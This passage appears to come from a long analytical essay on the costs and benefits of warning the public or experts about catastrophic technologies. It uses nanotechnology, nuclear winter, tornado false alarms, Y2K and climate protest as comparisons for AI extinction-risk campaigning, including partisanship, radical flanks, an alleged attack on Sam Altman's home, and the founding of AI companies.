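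Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out in 1992, six years after the popular one. By then "nanotechnology" was fashionable, and many scientists were using the word for very small particles and materials, which have little to do with assemblers. In 2000 the American government launched a large nanotechnology programme. The same year, the computer scientist Bill Joy published an article in *Wired* that brought the fear of grey goo to a wide audience. Researchers in the new field now had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler, since a frightening idea they thought impossible could reduce public support for their work.

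The most prominent of them was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 he made two objections in *Scientific American* to a machine that builds things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so the machine would need several "fingers" to control them all, and these would be too fat to fit into the space. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them.

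Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would hold reactive molecules in position and let them react through ordinary chemistry. He considered the general principle proven because ribosomes in living cells build proteins in a similar way. In 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they worked like enzymes, and that otherwise Drexler had to explain what chemistry they would use. Drexler referred him to the designs in *Nanosystems*, which did not use water.

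Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to a working molecular assembler or to a proof that one was impossible. Smalley's objection about "fat" and "sticky" fingers did not refute what Drexler had proposed, but Smalley was right that nobody had shown the proposed chemistry could make a wide range of products. A 2006 National Research Council report similarly concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and recommended experiments to find out.

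Smalley, a leading specialist, said that Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. He later became Drexler's most damaging critic, and ended his side of their exchange by accusing Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children".

In December 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Most of the money went to materials, electronics and medicine, and Drexler's programme got almost none of it. Drexler had given the field much of its early publicity, but its leading scientists now treated him as an outsider. In 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", and he and a colleague argued that a molecular factory would not need machines that could reproduce on their own.

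The order in which Drexler published was only partly to blame. Many chemists doubted assemblers for technical reasons and might have refused to fund them even if *Nanosystems* had come first. But the early publicity gave them another reason to reject Drexler himself. By the time he had a detailed technical case, critics could attack the grey goo story instead.

### What five cases can show

| Warning | First audience and main backer | Specialists | Public | Result | Was it right? |
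|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Physicists, then a president; Einstein | Divided at first, then engaged | Had read about it but had no part | A small committee, later a bomb | Yes about the bomb, no about Germany |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists; Berg and other leading researchers | Paused, then agreed on rules | Alarmed, then accepted the work with safeguards | Federal guidelines and local laws | The feared harm has not appeared |
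| Ozone, 1974 | Chemists, then the public; Molina and Rowland | Disagreed about its size for a decade | Bought fewer spray cans | National bans, then a treaty | Yes about the cause |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | The public; Sagan | Split over the model and the publicity | Paid great attention | No clear effect on policy | Still uncertain |
| Nanotechnology, 1986 | The public; Minsky | Mostly rejected assemblers | Fascinated, later worried | Money for other kinds of nanotechnology | No assembler exists to test it |

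Warnings that began with specialists seem to have fared better in the table. But the cases are not a random sample, and people remember some warnings much better than others. Fermi's story is memorable because the chain reaction worked. If his 10 per cent was a fair estimate, nine in ten fears of that kind would come to nothing, and few people would retell them. Wellerstein suggests that a visionary may just be a crank who later turns out to be correct. Grace asked him for other problems that people had foreseen years ahead and usefully prepared for. He could offer only nuclear-armed rockets and the hydrogen bomb, and in those cases foresight had led mainly to work on the weapons.

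Forgotten failures can also distort the comparison between experts and the public. Suppose campaigners take 40 warnings to the public and 40 privately to experts, and four of each succeed, a rate of 10 per cent for both. Everyone remembers the eight successes. Ten of the public failures are famous because they were embarrassing, but only one of the private failures leaves a record that anyone reads. A historian would then find four successes in 14 public warnings, or 29 per cent, and four in five private ones, or 80 per cent.

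The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the audience. Giving up CFCs in spray cans cost little, whereas giving up nuclear weapons would have required governments to trust their enemies. Satellite maps showed the ozone hole, but nobody could photograph a nuclear winter or grey goo. DuPont resisted restrictions on CFCs until it could expect to sell substitutes, whereas in 1974 there was hardly a biotechnology industry to resist Berg. With five cases and at least three such differences, it is impossible to tell how much the choice of audience contributed to the outcomes. Ord gives a similar warning about the case of the atomic bomb, which he compares to another traveller's journey in a nearby land rather than a map.

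Five cases can still disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. Ozone shows that a public campaign can work before experts agree, and Cambridge shows that frightened citizens do not always demand a ban once they have had time to hear the evidence. The petition of 1945 shows that eminent scientists with inside knowledge can fail completely. But these cases do not show how often each approach works. To estimate that, historians would have to list warnings from records made at the time, such as newspapers and government files, and trace what happened after each one, including those now forgotten.

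## What a premature or badly received warning costs

Carl Sagan's mistaken warning about the Kuwaiti oil fires gave critics an argument against his work on nuclear winter. People who warn about AI could lose trust in the same way. They could also make the subject partisan, get a bad reputation because of their most extreme supporters, or inspire someone to build the technology they fear.

### Lost trust after a false alarm

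The 2010 complaint about MIRI was that speakers with little credibility harm their cause. Robin Hanson worried in 2019 that even a sound cause could suffer if its supporters spoke too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts had been saying for 50 years that its time had come and had always been wrong. When someone eventually has good reason to say so, people may assume that person is just another enthusiast.

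Hanson thought this would be much less of a problem if AI risk had only its 100 experts, without the 100,000 fans, because a small group can keep the caveats in its warnings. Computer security experts, for example, describe the dangers fairly accurately, but most companies ignore their warnings. Hanson acknowledged that the fans had brought AI risk money and attention.

He also distinguished between saying that a pipe could break and saying that it will break soon. The second warning loses much more credibility if nothing happens. Suppose a listener thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or baseless. If the warning was of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, ten years without one should lower the listener's confidence in it only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the warning was of a 90 per cent chance, confidence should fall to 9 per cent. Real listeners may remember the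 word "extinction" but forget the percentage.

In 2023, soon after leading researchers signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, a writer who shared their concern suggested that the campaign might have succeeded too early. The writer thought AI that could cause extinction was probably more than ten years away. By 2028 people might have seen many useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had spoken out would look foolish just as the danger became acute. The writer advised campaigners to admit that they did not know when the danger would arrive, and to stay on good terms with people who warn about AI's present harms, who would look right in the meantime.

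Some readers replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would think the warnings silly. Another expected people to enjoy the benefits and conclude that the technology was harmless. So far the first reply looks more accurate. AI has advanced far faster than Hanson expected when he put human-level AI at least a century away, and polls in autumn 2026 found widespread concern. But some recent warnings, such as Christiano's, concern dangers only months away. If a year passed without disaster, that would not refute Christiano's warning, which gave only a chance of one, but critics would quote the warning anyway.

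Most tornado warnings turn out to be false alarms, and research is mixed on whether this makes people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12 to 29 per cent more people. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

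These results are compatible if people describe their own behaviour inaccurately, or if false alarms mainly affect a minority who then die in disproportionate numbers. Repeated false alarms can reduce trust within a single town. In Carnation, an American town where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *Briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, which can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source.

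People know within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but they may never agree on whether a warning about AI was false. The year 2000 computer problem is a closer comparison. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might act as if it were 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, on finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

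Programmers who warned about the year 2000 bug had good evidence that it was real, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch the software fail. Some uncorrected programs did cause harm. One in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Italy and Russia spent far less and also had little trouble, as sceptics pointed out, but they relied less on computers and could use software that others had corrected. Their experience therefore does not show how much of the spending elsewhere was wasted.

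If safety measures prevent an AI catastrophe, the warnings may look exaggerated, and nobody can run a test to show what would have happened without those measures. Campaigners can at least record smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and what people changed afterwards.

False alarms are mainly a danger for public campaigns, because headlines usually leave out how likely the disaster is and when it might happen. An official in a private meeting can ask about both.

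### Partisanship and capture

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a mass movement would harm the cause even if it attracted many people. Movements hold together around simple demands that rarely change, but useful AI policy changes often. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would by then have had an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can see whether deaths are falling. Members of an AI safety movement couldn't track the risk of extinction in this way, so Leicht expected them to drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies in general. Politicians could then satisfy them with rules that did nothing for safety.

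Leicht also feared that AI regulation would lose support it already had. In his view, 99 senators voted to let states keep their AI laws partly because opposition to the proposed federal ban on those laws looked spontaneous. If safety groups had visibly organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as "astroturf", a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign. He thought careful research organisations would suffer too, because many share funders with the protesters and the public would not tell them apart. He would rather see separate groups work on narrow issues, such as artists on copyright.

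Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, the organisation behind the British trial of AI messages, disagrees. She told Transformer that the climate movement includes some people who block roads, others who buy shares in energy companies and others who campaign for green candidates, and that it holds together because they all want to limit warming. Rogers thinks many technical and policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She was not sure that groups worried about AI could find a common goal, but suggested that they meet regularly and try.

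In a statement a month after Leicht's essay, the Future of Life Institute offered such a goal, a conditional ban on superintelligence. The ban does not depend on the details of current models, so it partly answers the objection about changing policy, but it does not help anyone who thinks a ban would be a mistake.

The danger that other groups will capture the campaign is harder to dismiss. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. His example was the dispute over how much water data centres use. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes an AI protest in London whose organisers had support from a group coordinating demonstrations against data centres the same weekend. The protesters the reporter asked had not been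 following that week's main AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The protest had evidently reached new people, whose aims may differ from those of the organisers.

Climate change shows how partisan a technical subject can become. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect if he became president. In the late 1990s about half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, had by then become the best-known person warning about the climate, and fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks had spent years opposing regulation.

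The largest climate marches and the school strikes came after the original partisan split, so a mass movement did not cause it. Politicians and industry could divide voters over AI in the same way without any protests. The Politico poll suggests that they had not done so by September 2026. Private persuasion carries this risk too, because a bill needs a sponsor and the sponsor usually belongs to a party.

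### What confrontational protest does to moderates

Sociologists call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderates by making their demands look reasonable, or harm them if the public blames the whole movement for the radicals' tactics. Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he found that radical action helped the moderate organisations.

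In autumn 2021, members of Insulate Britain repeatedly blocked motorways to demand that the government insulate every home in Britain by 2030. After three weeks, 72 per cent of people in a YouGov poll cited by InfluenceWatch opposed the protests. But Social Change Lab's researchers credit the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, which helped more moderate organisations win policy changes.

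The group announced in February 2022 that it had failed. That November the government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* presents the scheme as proof that disruptive protest works, but the fund had given the group money and so has an interest in that conclusion. Energy prices had also risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, which gave ministers a strong reason to save gas regardless of the protests. The scheme came to only about £35 per home, far less than the protesters wanted. The protests probably drew attention to insulation, but it is much less clear that they led to the scheme.

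Researchers have better evidence on Just Stop Oil, which disrupted roads, museums and sporting events from 2022 to 2025 to stop new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that it got far more press coverage than Greenpeace. In a survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Just 16 per cent of the public viewed it favourably.

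But public concern about climate change hardly moved. Support for banning new licences fell in summer 2023 and later recovered. Most of the fall was among Conservative voters, and Berglund and colleagues think these voters were following the Conservative government, whose energy secretary called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". The researchers conclude that the group neither raised nor lowered public support for climate policy, though ministers used it to justify harsher laws against protest. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had belonged to similar groups.

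Experiments also suggest that activists damage their own reputation more than their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, in Australia and Britain, in which people read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Those who read about the blockade thought less of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a larger trial, in which 2,573 British adults each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. They then gave the environment more weight as an issue than 649 people who had read nothing. Using real articles made the trial realistic, but it measured attitudes immediately after reading.

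These results may not carry over to AI. Most Britons already cared about the climate, so an unpopular group could not easily change their minds about it. Someone who first hears about extinction from AI because of a blocked road has no earlier opinion about it. Leicht adds that a radical flank helps moderates only when the public clearly distinguishes the two. That is difficult when they share funders, or when a research institute's president speaks at a protest, as Soares did in San Francisco.

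### Threats and violence

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Transformer reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old Texan threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home at about 4 a.m., setting fire to an outside gate, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. The accused man was carrying an "anti-AI" document he had written, according to an FBI affidavit cited in Reuters' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026). His writings mentioned "our impending extinction", according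 to court documents quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

The accused pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyer said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had been in a mental health crisis, and the judge granted her request for an evaluation, according to El Nuevo Día's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026).

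If the allegations are true, the attacker feared extinction, among other things. The allegations do not show that a particular campaign caused the attack, or how much any illness contributed. The climate research offers little reassurance, because the "extreme" protesters it studied only blocked roads and sprayed paint. An attempt to kill someone would be terrible even if it did not change public opinion.

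Public campaigns carry most of this risk because they cannot choose who hears them. They can forbid their members to break the law, as PauseAI does, but that rule does not apply to non-members who read the warning.

### Warnings that inspired AI companies

A persuaded researcher or investor may decide to build the dangerous technology first and more carefully. Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb, for example, led him to press for American research. Concern about AI played some part in the founding or funding of three of the leading AI companies.

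Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already took the danger of superintelligence seriously. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's conference that year, and Thiel's investment fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested, partly to stay close to a technology that worried them. Google bought the company in 2014.

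The purchase worried Musk and Altman. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others started OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board to influence its approach to safety. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, who had disagreed with the company partly over safety, founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

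Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and the companies' founders also had scientific and commercial ambitions. Still, people who were trying to prevent a disaster clearly helped these companies get started.

Critics argue that this made the disaster more likely. Each new company gave the others a reason to hurry, as Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Each also justified itself by pointing to less careful rivals. Defenders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and better chips would have helped anyone building those models. In their view, the world gained companies that pay for safety research and have leaders willing to call for a slowdown.

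Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe would have been 20 per cent without these companies, and that they raised it to 25 per cent by speeding up the race. Their safety work would then have to remove a fifth of the higher risk just to get back to 20 per cent. Settling the dispute would require knowing by how many years the companies sped up the race and how much their safety work will achieve, and nobody knows either.

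This harm comes mainly from persuading specialists and investors, since few members of the public can start an AI company. Bostrom's bestseller shows that the two audiences overlap. But before 2015 the warnings had been much more effective at reaching people who could build AI than people who could regulate it. Anyone who warns builders should therefore ask them for something specific, because a worried engineer who isn't told what would help may decide that the answer is to start a safer AI company.

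### The cost of saying nothing

Staying quiet avoids false alarms but leaves people unprepared if the danger is real. When American weather forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before warning of a tornado, they gave fewer false alarms but also missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit.

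A simple rule describes the choice. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm that a warning would be expected to prevent if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth giving when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is 99 times C, a warning is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. This is why people who fear extinction can accept a good deal of embarrassment. But L depends on whether anyone acts on the warning. If the warning is 100 times less likely to change what happens, the danger must be about 50 per cent likely for the warning to be worthwhile. The rule also leaves out harm that a warning does when the danger is real, such as speeding up a race.

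Moderation has a drawback too, because asking for less doesn't guarantee getting it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes safety advocates who rejected a pause as politically unrealistic and hoped for gradual progress, but still lost on SB 1047.

Staying silent does the most harm in private persuasion. Someone who keeps quiet about extinction to protect a relationship with an official may lose access to that official before ever giving the warning. A public campaign can also wait too long, but its supporters are more likely to notice and complain.
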